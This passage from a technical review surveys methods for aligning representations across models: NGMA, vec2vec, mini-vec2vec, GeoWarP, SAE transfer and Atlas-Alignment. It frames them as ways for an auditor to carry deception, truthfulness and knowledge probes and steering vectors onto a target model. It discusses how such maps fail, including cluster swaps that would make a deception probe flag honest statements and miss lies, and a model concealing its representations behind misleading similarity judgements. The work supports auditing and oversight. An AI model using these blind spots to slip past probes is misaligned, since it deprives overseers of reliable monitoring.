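The largest gap is on the clothes models with different priors, where NGMA scored 0.871 and GeoWarP scored 0.065. This gap is weaker evidence about matching without pairs than it appears, because even a rotation fitted to the true pairs scored only 0.071. No rotation, including GeoWarP's, could have aligned these models well. Relative representations, with class averages as anchors, scored 0.002 on the same models. When the clothes models had the same prior, NGMA was barely ahead of GeoWarP.

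NGMA's advantage came largely from the path lengths described earlier, which depend on how much the data change along the way. It approximates them by rebuilding the image at 32 small steps along a straight line between two representations and adding up the changes. Between two models with different priors, these path lengths had a correlation above 0.97, compared with only 0.71 for straight-line distances on digits and 0.61 on clothes. When NGMA used straight-line distances throughout, its score on the clothes models with different priors fell from 0.871 to 0.051.

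The choice of distance affected the scores even when both samples contained the same images in an unknown order. NGMA scored between 0.990 and 0.999 on digits and clothes. When the priors differed, it scored 0.353 on digits and 0.679 on clothes with a coupling based on straight-line distances.

### Faces matched to their mirror images

The averages for faces combine two very different outcomes. Syrota and colleagues ran 35 trials with various pairs of models and samples of faces. NGMA found the correct map in 28, with an R@1 of about 0.95 or higher. In the other seven, its R@1 was at most 0.11.

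In all seven failures, the map sent faces to their mirror images. When the researchers flipped the images in the second model and tested again, the maps found the flipped version of the right face 91% to 99% of the time. The data are almost symmetric because flipping every image preserves the distances between them, and a face is about as common as its mirror image.

When Gromov-Wasserstein transport ran without the linear program, the objective, J, was between 0.0103 and 0.0108 in failed trials and between 0.0104 and 0.0106 in successful ones. Three of the ten failed trials succeeded when the solver started from the linear program. A better start therefore helps, but an auditor still couldn't tell from J whether a map was correct.

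A similar failure could ruin an audit. Suppose a model's activations for true and false statements form two clusters of about the same size and shape. A map that swapped the clusters might preserve the distances almost perfectly, and a deception probe applied through it would flag honest statements and miss lies. No one has shown that language models have this near-symmetry, but a low J can't rule it out. A few known pairs could reveal the swap, as in the example of the four reviews.

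### Models trained on different data

Two language models usually have different training data. Syrota and colleagues tested a similar case using pairs of models of gene activity in single lung cells, with each model in a pair trained on different cells from the same four donors. At the largest training size, NGMA picked the right cell out of 10,000 for 38% of cells, compared with 13% for GeoWarP and 62% for a map fitted to the true pairs.

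It did much better at finding the right type of cell, getting 93% correct. For an auditor, that would again be like finding the right topic but not the right statement.

### Could an auditor use NGMA?

The image and cell models had at most 32 numbers per representation, whereas a language model's activation has thousands. NGMA's maps also require both models to have the same width, although the Gromov-Wasserstein objective doesn't. An auditor could compress the wider activations, but might lose the information they were looking for.

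Computing the distances is also slow. For 15,000 faces, it took about 810 hours on one GPU for each model, while finding the coupling took at most 2.3 hours. Most of the 810 hours went to rebuilding images at every step between every pair of representations, using eight decoders (networks that turn representations back into images).

The biggest obstacle is that the auditor needs access to the target's decoder, as well as its representations, to compute these distances. A chat model has no decoder that turns an activation back into the original text. The closest equivalent may be to insert artificial activations into the model, run the remaining layers and measure how the next-token probabilities change. This would require more access than the auditor needs to get paired data.

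An auditor who has only stored activations would have to use straight-line or cosine distances instead. With straight-line distances throughout, NGMA scored 0.949 on digits when both models had the same bell-shaped prior, but 0.536 on clothes and 0.387 on faces.

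## How well unpaired methods have worked

Unlike NGMA, several methods need only the vectors. Researchers have tested some of them on text, but nearly always with embedding models rather than the activations inside a chat model.

### vec2vec

vec2vec, the method that Jha and colleagues used to infer facts about private texts, trains small neural networks to translate an embedding t from an unknown model into the space of a known one:

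F(t) = B(T(A(t)))

The network A converts t to a shared space, T processes it there, and B converts the result to the known model's space. Each model has its own A and B, but they share T. The training has four goals:

- Translated embeddings should look like real ones. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the two apart, while the translator learns to make that impossible. This is known as adversarial training.
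- Converting an embedding to the shared space and back to its own space should return the same embedding.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should also return the same embedding. This is called cycle consistency.
- The dot products between embeddings should stay consistent across the two spaces, much as Gromov-Wasserstein transport tries to preserve distances.

The first goal isn't enough by itself, because a translator could reproduce the cloud's overall shape while sending each text to the wrong place. In one experiment, dropping either of the last two goals cut top-1 accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00.

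The researchers trained vec2vec on each model's embeddings of a million short passages, with no passage in common. The passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of user queries and answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the embeddings of new texts and measured how often the candidate nearest to the translation was the right one. Three of the five models they compared started from the same older model, BERT, so the table separates translations among those three from the rest.

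| Texts | Candidates | Top-1, both models from BERT | Top-1, different origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| New passages from Natural Questions | 8,192 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.46 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.60 |

The last column is the proper test of the method, because the BERT-based models hardly needed aligning. Using their embeddings unchanged gave a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00 on Natural Questions. On medical records, vec2vec sometimes scored lower than the unchanged embeddings, with 0.54 compared to 0.98 between two of these models, gte and e5.

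An inaccurate map can still preserve some information. Vec2vec found the right medical record only 8% of the time when translating between Granite and gte, two models of different origins. But when Jha and colleagues compared each translated record with a list of disease descriptions, at least one of the ten nearest descriptions was correct for 36% of records, versus 13% without translation and 100% with gte's own embeddings.

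They also tried several transport methods on an easier task, in which both models had processed the same 8,192 texts and the methods only had to match each text across the two models. For models of different origins, Gromov-Wasserstein transport did best, but its top-1 accuracy was 0.00. The correct text ranked between 2,664th and 3,888th on average, which is better than the 4,096th expected by chance but too low to be useful. For the BERT-based models, a method that compares the vectors directly scored 1.00, as one would expect if the vectors were already compatible.

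The main problem with vec2vec is that its results vary from run to run. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, each of which took one to seven days on a GPU. Schnaus and colleagues reran it on the same five models, with 250,000 passages per model, and averaged over runs instead. They found that 41% of the candidates were closer to the translated vector than the correct one was, compared with 50% for random guessing. Five of the ten pairs of models were at or near chance. Schnaus and colleagues point out that someone without paired data can't tell which run is best. That would also be true of an auditor, so the averages are a better guide to what an auditor could expect.

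vec2vec also needs a lot of data. With a million embeddings from one model but only 10,000 from the other, its top-1 accuracy was 0.01. It rose to 0.81 with 50,000.

### Matching clusters before texts

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, dropped adversarial training and looked for a rotation instead. The method relies on the fact that two samples can cover the same topics even if they have no texts in common. A question about football in one sample may have no exact partner in the other, but the cluster of questions about sport probably does. It works as follows:

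1. Subtract each model's average embedding and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and compute the similarities between the cluster centres. Pair the centres so that the similarities within one model agree as well as possible with those within the other. Repeat this 30 times, because both the clustering and the pairing can go wrong.
3. Treat the paired centres as anchors, and describe each text by its similarities to them. Match each text from the first model with the average of the 50 most similar texts from the second.
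4. Fit a rotation to these matches with orthogonal Procrustes.
5. Apply the rotation, match each text with its nearest neighbours again, and refit. Repeat this 50 to 100 times, averaging each new rotation with the previous map.
6. Correct the map once more using 500 clusters.

Step 2 is essentially Gromov-Wasserstein transport on 20 points instead of thousands. On the same five models, Dar reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 for every pair, using about 26,000 sentences per model. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. For one pair, gtr and gte, the method sometimes converged to a worse map. Using 30 clusters made this rarer, and even the failed runs had a top-1 accuracy of about 0.9.

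These scores make the maps look more accurate than they are. Once the averages are subtracted, the cosine similarity between a mapped embedding and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.71. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the correct embedding that the mapped one captures, roughly a quarter to a half. That is enough for retrieval, because similarities to unrelated texts are mostly close to zero in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But a probe reads a single direction, and that direction might be in the part the map gets wrong. Some of the shortfall may reflect real differences between the models, which no rotation could remove.

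### GeoWarP

GeoWarP, the method that Schnaus and colleagues also used with a few known pairs, starts from the same idea. Without any pairs, it has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 embeddings from each model, sort them into 30 clusters, and pair the centres with a better solver than mini-vec2vec's. Repeat this 30 times, which gives 900 pairs of centres.
2. Score how well a text x from the first model matches a text y from the second. The score is the average of (x·a)(y·b) over all pairs of centres a and b.
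3. Match texts one to one so that the total score is as high as possible, and fit a rotation with Procrustes.
4. Draw new batches of 10,000, match them one to one under the current rotation, and refit. Repeat this 100 times.

For example, suppose there are only two pairs of centres, one for sport and one for cooking. A text in the first model has similarities of 0.8 to sport and 0.1 to cooking. It scores (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2)/2 = 0.29 with a text in the second model whose similarities are 0.7 and 0.2, but only 0.085 with one whose similarities are 0.1 and 0.9.

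The researchers tested how much the starting point matters by replacing the first step and skipping the last. The table shows the share of candidates that are closer to the mapped vector than the correct candidate is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Starting point | Two text models (gtr and gte) | Images and captions |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein, random start | 0.455 | 0.432 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, usual start | 0.527 | 0.316 |
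| 30 clusters, mini-vec2vec's solver | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| 30 clusters, GeoWarP's solver | 0.000 | 0.076 |

Gromov-Wasserstein transport on 1,024 individual texts did no better than chance for the two text models. Matching clusters instead of individual texts aligned the same models almost perfectly, so their geometry contains enough information to align them. Plain Gromov-Wasserstein transport probably fails because individual texts have no exact partners and the solver gets stuck in local optima, as in the examples above.

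With all four steps, GeoWarP aligned all ten pairs of text models almost perfectly. The correct text's average rank was 2.2 or better out of 8,192 for every pair. In the same tests, mini-vec2vec did equally well on most pairs, but for gtr and gte the correct text's average rank was 20.6 and varied a lot between runs.

### Images and captions

Aligning image models with language models is harder. Schnaus and colleagues combined seven image models with three language models, giving 21 pairs. For each pair, they fitted a map on photographs and on captions of other photographs, then tested it on 40,504 new photographs with their captions.

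| Method | Share of captions closer than the correct one | Number of captions |
|---|---|---|
| mini-vec2vec | 0.223 | about 9,000 |
| GeoWarP | 0.154 | about 6,200 |
| CLIP | 0.0006 | about 24 |

vec2vec was generally close to chance. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with text from 400 million known pairs, so it shows how much better paired data can be. GeoWarP's maps were still accurate enough to sort small photographs into ten categories correctly 47% of the time, without any labelled examples.

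Results vary widely around the average. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, ran the same kind of alignment five times for each of 21 pairs and got a similar average of 0.146. In 68 of the 105 runs, more than 5% of captions were closer than the correct one, which they counted as a failure.

They then reduced the error to 0.0099, with no failures, by aligning many models at once. They ran all the image models on the same images, joined the vectors end to end and compressed them into one shared image space. They did the same for the text models. They aligned the two shared spaces without any pairs, then used ordinary Procrustes to connect each model to its own shared space. For one difficult pair of models, this worked slightly better than aligning them directly with 1,000 known pairs. The whole procedure took 36 minutes on a 20-core processor, about as long as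 aligning a single pair of models.

An auditor could easily do half of this by running several open reference models on the same texts. The other half would require several sets of vectors from the target's side for the same hidden texts. A developer that stored activations from many layers would have something similar, but layers of one model differ less than separate models do, so pooling them might not help as much.

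Schnaus and colleagues also found that unpaired alignment works only if the two models already arrange their data in similar ways. They measured this similarity with linear CKA, which accounted for 73% of the variation in GeoWarP's error on images and captions. They also tried 14 combinations of data from the sciences and language. Alignment did no better than chance on six of them, including galaxy images with galaxy spectra, and all six had a CKA of 0.25 or lower. CKA requires paired data, though, so an auditor without pairs couldn't use it to predict whether alignment would work.

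Another of the 14 tests aligned two kinds of measurement on single cells. In the run chosen as typical, the map kept four types of cell apart but swapped two of them. So the kind of swap that would ruin a deception probe happens with real data.

### Rotating one cloud onto the other

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, skip the matching step and search directly for the rotation that makes the two clouds overlap most. They scale every vector to length 1 and look for the rotation or reflection R that maximizes

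J(R) = the average of exp(−θᵢⱼ²/2σ²) over all i and j

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the first model's vector i, after rotation, and the second model's vector j. A pair of vectors contributes 1 to the average if they point the same way, and almost nothing if the angle between them is much larger than σ. J is therefore high when the dense regions of the two clouds overlap. The method starts from a random rotation and adjusts it step by step to increase J. It can easily get stuck, so the researchers started it 50 times and kept the rotation with the highest J. They report that finding a decent alignment takes about an hour.

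The method was tested by joining the first part of one image classifier to the second part of another. The table shows the percentage of images that the combined classifier labelled correctly.

| Images | Rotation fitted to 1,024 pairs | This method, no pairs | An earlier method, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.8 | 96.6 | 27.7 |
| Objects, 10 kinds | 73.5 | 72.8 | 19.6 |
| Objects, 100 kinds | 34.5 | 31.2 | 1.4 |

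The method nearly matched the rotation fitted to known pairs, but the conditions were easy. The two classifiers had the same design and training data, and both seem to have processed the same 1,024 images. For CLIP and for word vectors in English and French, Narayanaswamy and colleagues say the method often still needs some known pairs. Language models would probably be at least as hard.

### Matching what a model reports

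All the methods described so far need vectors from both models. An auditor who can only exchange text with a chat model could ask the model how similar various things are and use the answers as a table of distances. Gromov-Wasserstein transport needs only such tables, so it can compare the chat model's answers with those from any other source.

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared colour similarity judgements from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of people with typical and atypical colour vision. The method matched the colours using only these judgements, without the colours' names, and the researchers counted how many it matched correctly.

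A good match would show that the model's answers have a similar structure to people's, but not how the model represents colours internally. A chat model could have learned from its training text that orange is close to red, and say so even if its activations for the two words were far apart. This is a bigger problem for an auditor looking for deception, because a model that conceals what it represents could also give misleading similarity judgements.

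The result also isn't the kind of alignment map an auditor needs, because it pairs items whose names the researchers already know and gives no vectors they could apply a probe to. The method could help reveal unusual associations in a model's answers, but it is a form of black-box testing.

### From embeddings to middle layers

No published experiment appears to have aligned the middle layers of two language models without any known pairs. The closest is a test by Schnaus and colleagues that used hidden states from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, as one of three sources of text vectors. They prompted the model to imagine what each caption would look like, then averaged its hidden states over the tokens in its reply.

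On short captions, this worked about as well as using embedding models. With the image model DINOv2, the error was only 0.02. But on three collections of long, detailed captions, none of the unpaired methods could reliably align the language model with the image models, although the embedding models still worked. The researchers suggest that imagining the scene adds visual detail to a short caption but little to a long one. The result can therefore depend on the prompt and on how one averages the hidden states, and an auditor who had only stored activations could choose neither. The test also compared a language model with image models, not with another language model.

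Better evidence that good maps between hidden states exist comes from paired data. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studied language models that had each learned only one language. A single rotation, fitted to sentences and their translations, mapped hidden states from one model to another. When the researchers rotated an English model's activation and inserted it into a German model, the German model usually completed a factual sentence with the English model's answer. Both mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP search for this kind of rotation, but these experiments don't show that either method could find it without pairs.

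Several factors should make middle layers harder to align than embeddings, starting with training. Training an embedding model directly optimizes the distances between texts, so those distances should be similar in different models. Next-token prediction doesn't directly optimize distances in a chat model's middle layers. Jha and colleagues only conjecture that models can be aligned if they were trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. When they tried vec2vec on CLIP's text embeddings, which CLIP learned by matching text with images, top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.72.

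Middle layers also produce a vector for every token, and the clusters among these vectors might reflect punctuation, position in the text or the current word rather than topics. Such clusters might still correspond across models, but different tokenizers would make that less likely. Using only each text's last token would avoid some of this problem but leave far fewer vectors. The few coordinates with extreme values that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found could also dominate the similarities that these methods compare.

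Choosing which layers to match is also difficult. An auditor without pairs can guess that layers at the same relative depth correspond, but can't run the searches that Chen and colleagues or Sudakov and colleagues used, because those rely on paired activations.

Even a successful alignment might miss the distinctions that matter most in an audit. Schnaus and colleagues found that image and language models agree much more on how clusters relate to one another than on how items relate within a cluster. By most measures, the ten main directions of variation accounted for nearly all the agreement. An honest and a dishonest answer to the same question would probably fall in the same cluster. The near-perfect results for text embeddings suggest that two language models should agree more closely than this, but those results come from texts on many different subjects.

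The data also made the tests easier, because both samples usually came from the same collection. When Schnaus and colleagues took photographs from one collection and captions from another, GeoWarP's average error rose from 0.154 to 0.236. An auditor with activations from unknown conversations would have to guess which texts to run through the reference model.

Researchers could measure how much these problems matter with a fairly small experiment. They could run two open chat models on different conversations, use mini-vec2vec or GeoWarP to align a middle layer of one model with a middle layer of the other, and then score the resulting map on conversations that both models had processed.

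## Applying the reference model's tools through the map

An auditor with an alignment map can either send the target's activations through the map and apply the reference model's tools unchanged, or rewrite the tools to work on the target's activations directly. For probes, both methods give the same scores. Steering always requires mapping back from the reference to the target, because the target has to keep running on its own activations.

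### Probes and steering vectors move differently

Let t be the target's activation on some input and r the reference's activation on the same input. The auditor can fit a map in each direction:

- from the target to the reference: r ≈ Bt + b
- from the reference to the target: t ≈ Fr + f

Suppose w is a probe built in the reference. Its score on a mapped activation is

w·(Bt + b) = (Bᵀw)·t + w·b

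where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. The probe's direction in the target is therefore Bᵀw. The constant w·b raises or lowers every score equally, so the auditor needs it only to keep the probe's old threshold.

A steering vector is a change δ added to an activation r. Adding it changes the second map's output from Fr + f to F(r + δ) + f, a difference of Fδ. The steering vector in the target is therefore Fδ, which does not depend on the offset f.

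If the map is a rotation, the two rules give the same vector, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose. In the earlier example of four reviews, the direction (1, 0) became (0, 1) under both rules. The rules differ when one model's space is stretched relative to the other's.

Suppose the target doubles the reference's first coordinate and halves its second. Then F is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 0.5) and B is diag(0.5, 2). The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) for steering and (0.5, 2) for probing. The cosine between these is 2/4.25, or 0.47, so they are 62 degrees apart. The table shows what happens if the auditor mixes up the two directions.

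| Activation in the reference | Probe score | Activation in the target | Score with (0.5, 2) | Score with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, −3) | −2 | (2, −1.5) | −2 | 3.25 (wrong sign) |
| (−1, 3) | 2 | (−2, 1.5) | 2 | −3.25 (wrong sign) |

The first coordinate is twice as large in the target, so a probe has to give it half the weight, but a push along it has to be twice as big.

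### Sparse autoencoders need both maps

To carry an SAE over, Chen and colleagues send the target's activation to the reference, apply the SAE there, and send the reconstruction back. All the steps except σ are affine, so they combine into a single new SAE that runs in the target. In the row notation used earlier for SAEs, let xP↓ + b↓ be the map from the target to the reference and xP↑ + b↑ the map back. The new SAE has:

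- encoder weights P↓W_e and bias b↓W_e + b_e
- decoder weights W_dP↑ and bias b_dP↑ + b↑

The same two rules apply to the encoder W_e and the decoder W_d, because each column of W_e is in effect a probe for one feature and each row of W_d is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. The features keep their order, so they keep their labels. An auditor who only wants to know which features are active needs only the encoder and the map from the target to the reference.

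### What a narrower reference model misses

The two Gemma 2 models that Chen and colleagues used have widths of 3,584 and 2,304. A linear map from the larger to the smaller has a rank of at most 2,304, so it sends at least 1,280 independent directions to zero. If the target's activation changes only along those directions, the mapped activation stays the same, and so does every probe score and SAE feature computed from it.

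A smaller example is the map from three dimensions to two that sends (x, y, z) to (x + z, y). The activations (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2) both map to (3, 1), so the reference model's tools can't distinguish them. The lost direction is (1, 0, −1), which the map sends to zero. The auditor can find this direction from the map and measure how much the target's activations vary along it, but the reference model's tools can't show what that variation means.

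The lost directions make up 36% of the larger Gemma's dimensions, but they may matter less for ordinary text than that share suggests. Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's activations to the smaller model and back, then let the larger model finish its computation. Next-token loss rose by 13% for Gemma, 4.7% for Pythia and 1.4% for GPT-2. These increases include the maps' other errors, so the GPT-2 result in particular suggests that little of the information needed for typical predictions was lost. This is only limited reassurance for an auditor, because regression keeps the directions that help predict the reference's activations, and something that only the target learned is more likely to be in the directions that are lost.

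If the target is narrower than the reference, a map from the target to the reference can preserve all of the target's directions. The map back to the target can't preserve all of the reference's directions, so some of the reference's steering vectors will lose part or all of their effect.

### Truthfulness and sentiment across three model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge regressions between the models on 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences, using one layer just under halfway through each model. They then transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to the other two, which gave 12 comparisons.

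They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models' own probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98. For steering, they measured how far a vector shifted the model towards true answers or positive words. They compared vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

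The table shows the percentage of the target's own performance that the carried tools retained. For probes, performance is AUROC minus 0.5.

| Reference and target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
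| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes retained 81% to 91%, and steering vectors retained less than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons. These percentages slightly overstate how well the probes work. Moving the truthfulness probe from Llama to Qwen, for example, lowered its AUROC from 0.96 to about 0.87, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 4% to 13%. Across the 12 comparisons, such errors became roughly two to four times as common. An auditor searching thousands of transcripts for a few lies would get many more false alarms.

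The gap between probing and steering is also less certain than the 11-out-of-12 result suggests. AUROC can't exceed 1, which compresses differences between good probes. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes retained 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance. The comparisons also aren't independent, since they all involve the same three models.

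Some of the loss probably comes from the maps rather than from real differences between the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new Wikipedia sentences but only 13% to 47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. Fitting the maps on texts more like these might have helped, as it did for Gorbett and Jana.

The researchers also deliberately used the wrong rule, moving probes as if they were steering vectors. In Gemma, the probes retained between −10% and 17% of the AUROC above chance. Elsewhere, they retained 62% to 87%. An auditor who made this mistake could therefore get reasonable results on one target and nothing on another, and might conclude that the second model doesn't represent the concept.

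A single rotation fitted by Procrustes avoids this problem because it moves both kinds of tool in the same way. It transferred probes about as well as regression in ten of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, which transferred sentiment probes into Gemma, the rotation retained 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for regression.

Even with the right rule, a carried steering vector can work without resembling the target model's own vector. Of the two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma, one was nearly at right angles to Gemma's own vector (cosine −0.02) and the other pointed slightly away from it (cosine −0.17). Yet they had 70% and 72% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that Gemma's own vector lies mostly along directions unrelated to sentiment. An auditor who compared only directions would have rejected both vectors.

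### Detecting what the target doesn't know

In the tests above, the text contains the concept, so an auditor could find it by running the text through the reference model and using the original probe. The map is useful for facts about the target that the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the target knows the answer to a question.

Sadeghi and Becker tested something close to this. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, allowed it to reply "I don't know", and collected six answers to each question. They then trained a probe on activations from just before the answer to predict whether none of the six would be correct. These labels agreed only moderately from model to model.

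Probes transferred from another model had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93 on the target, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for the target's own probes. This is encouraging, since the probes came from a model with different knowledge. However, on 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer, the model's main answer was a refusal to guess, so the probe mostly predicted when the target would decline to answer. Some questions may also be so obscure that they are hard for every model, and a probe that detected obscurity would then work on any target.

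Steering vectors again carried over less well. The target's own vector made the target model decline many questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly and inconsistently. Vectors from other models had 30% to 79% of that effect.

Sudakov and colleagues used MATCHA to transfer a probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained a probe at each layer of the reference model, chose the best one and applied it to activations mapped from the target. The table shows the average AUROC over all 42 ordered pairs of models, grouped by which model has more layers.

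| Method | Equal depth | Target deeper than reference | Target shallower than reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Same translation, layers matched by relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Separate linear regression for each layer | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Matching individual coordinates | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

The probe's AUROC is 0.66 to 0.69, so when it compares an incorrect answer with a correct one, it ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time. An auditor could use it to choose which answers to check first, but not to decide whether a particular answer was incorrect.

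The last two rows are surprising given the earlier retrieval results. Matching individual coordinates almost never found the right prompt, while the separate regressions found it more than half the time. Yet the probe worked better through the coordinate method. A map's retrieval accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a given probe will work through it.

### Features and languages within a model family

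Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs from smaller models to larger ones in the same family without further training. The table shows how much of the variation in activations the SAE left unexplained and how much next-token loss rose when its reconstruction replaced the real activation.

| Smaller and larger model | Unexplained in the smaller | Unexplained in the larger | Added loss in the smaller | Added loss in the larger |
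|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For Gemma, the SAE left 21% unexplained in the model it was built for and 42% in the larger model. The SAEs carried over to the larger model were much better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on that model.

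Some features can still work when reconstruction is poor. To classify GPT-2's features, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the meaning. They called a feature structural if it responded to every version of a sentence, such as a feature for the last comma in a list. They called the rest semantic, such as a feature for food. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to predicting the next token agreed between the two models.

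Structural features carried over fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to carry over either very well or very badly. A deception feature would presumably be semantic, so an auditor can't assume it works just because most of the SAE's features do.

The researchers also used the map to transfer steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. They built each vector from 100 sentence pairs in European Parliament proceedings and tested it on 163 English prompts. The table shows what percentage of the larger Gemma's answers were in the intended language.

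| Language | Larger model's own vector | Vector carried from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 |

Vectors for languages that are common on the web generally carried over better. The researchers had fitted the map on English-language web text, which contains some German and Spanish but very little Greek. The map may therefore have had too few Greek examples to carry the Greek vector over well. The same could happen with deception if the fitting texts rarely involve it. The target's own vector isn't always the best available, since the carried one worked far better for French.

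An auditor with plenty of activations can also train an SAE starting from the carried one. For the Pythia pair, this took 30% to 50% less computation to reach high accuracy than training from scratch. The features also moved less from their starting directions than randomly initialised ones did, so some of the old labels may still apply, but the auditor would have to check them.

### Atlas-Alignment: a labelled SAE as a dictionary

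Puri and colleagues skip the reference model's ordinary activations and align the target directly with the features of a labelled SAE, which they call a Concept Atlas. They mainly used an SAE for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with about 16,000 features. The method works as follows:

1. Run the same texts through both models. For each text, record the highest value that each SAE feature reaches at any token, and do the same for each component of the target layer. A component is a neuron in a feed-forward layer or a coordinate of the residual stream. Taking the highest value avoids having to match tokens.
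2. Scale each text's list of values to length 1, then fit a matrix T by orthogonal Procrustes. Each row of T describes one component of the target as a weighted mix of atlas features.
3. Write a query q, which is a list with a 1 for every atlas feature whose label fits the concept and a 0 for the rest.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between q and each row of T. The result is a list s with one score for each component of the target.

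Suppose the atlas has only three features, labelled chess, dreams and cars, and one neuron's row in T is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A query for chess is (1, 0, 0), so the neuron scores 0.8. The highest-scoring components show where the target represents the concept.

The list s is also a steering vector. While the target runs, the researcher replaces an activation a with a + λs, rescaled to a's original length, where λ sets the steering strength. When Puri and colleagues did this in Llama with four features about dogs and cats, a joke about a scarecrow became one about a cat that joins a band.

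Procrustes requires the atlas to have at least as many features as the target has components, so the target's components don't have to share a smaller space and the rank limit described above doesn't apply. But the map can still describe those components only in terms of Gemma's features. If a Llama neuron responds to something Gemma never learned, its row in T will still be a mix of Gemma's labels, which could be misleading.

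#### Finding concepts

One test measured whether atlas features pick out the same texts after translation. For 100 random features, the researchers ranked 500,000 new texts by how similar the target's activations were to s, then checked whether the texts that activated the original feature ranked first. In feed-forward layers of GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, the AUROC was mostly between 0.81 and 0.86. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.05 for a random order. The top of the ranking therefore contains many relevant texts but also many false positives.

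Another test started from 454 neurons in Llama that already had reliable descriptions. A language model wrote 20 texts to fit each description, and the researchers used Gemma's SAE features on those texts as the query. The method nearly always ranked the right neuron first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97.

This test was easier than an audit would be. The researchers had excluded neurons with unreliable descriptions and neurons that didn't respond most strongly to their own texts. The score they give for random guessing, 0.015, is also what one would expect if each neuron competed only with the other 453, rather than with the thousands in its layer.

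The results for one Llama layer depended heavily on the number of shared texts:

| Texts used to fit the map | Average precision of the text ranking | Mean reciprocal rank of the right neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 500,000 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

An auditor would get most of the benefit from 50,000 texts, but an auditor limited to 1,000 prompts would do much worse.

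#### Steering

To test steering, the researchers used ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, and had the steered model continue 32 short prompts. A language model judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. The score is how much steering raised the share of continuations that expressed the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible rise. The score is taken at whichever steering strength worked best.

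The researchers also compared carried vectors, which they computed in the atlas and translated through T, with vectors built in Llama itself. Both kinds came from labelled example texts.

| Llama layer | Random vector | Carried vector | Llama's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| 12 | 3 | 38 | 49 |
| 19 | 2 | 37 | 51 |
| 25 | 3 | 28 | 34 |
| 30 | 3 | 38 | 38 |

On average, the carried vectors scored 5.6 points lower than Llama's own, reaching about 85% of their score. That is better than most of Sadeghi and Becker's steering results, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. This is probably in part because the ten concepts are mostly topics, which may be easier to carry over than truthfulness. The score also doesn't penalise incoherent text, so a vector could do well by making the model repeat words about a topic such as gardening.

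Queries made only from feature labels, with no example texts, scored between 27 and 55 in single layers of Llama and 85 when the researchers steered five layers at once. These queries are the most convenient for an auditor, who would only need to search the labels.

### Tools carried through unpaired maps

All the results above come from maps fitted on paired data. Puri and colleagues mention vec2vec but set it aside because training it takes a lot of compute. Some of the unpaired experiments described earlier did transfer a simple tool, such as a list of disease descriptions or half of an image classifier, but they used embeddings and image models rather than a chat model's middle layers.

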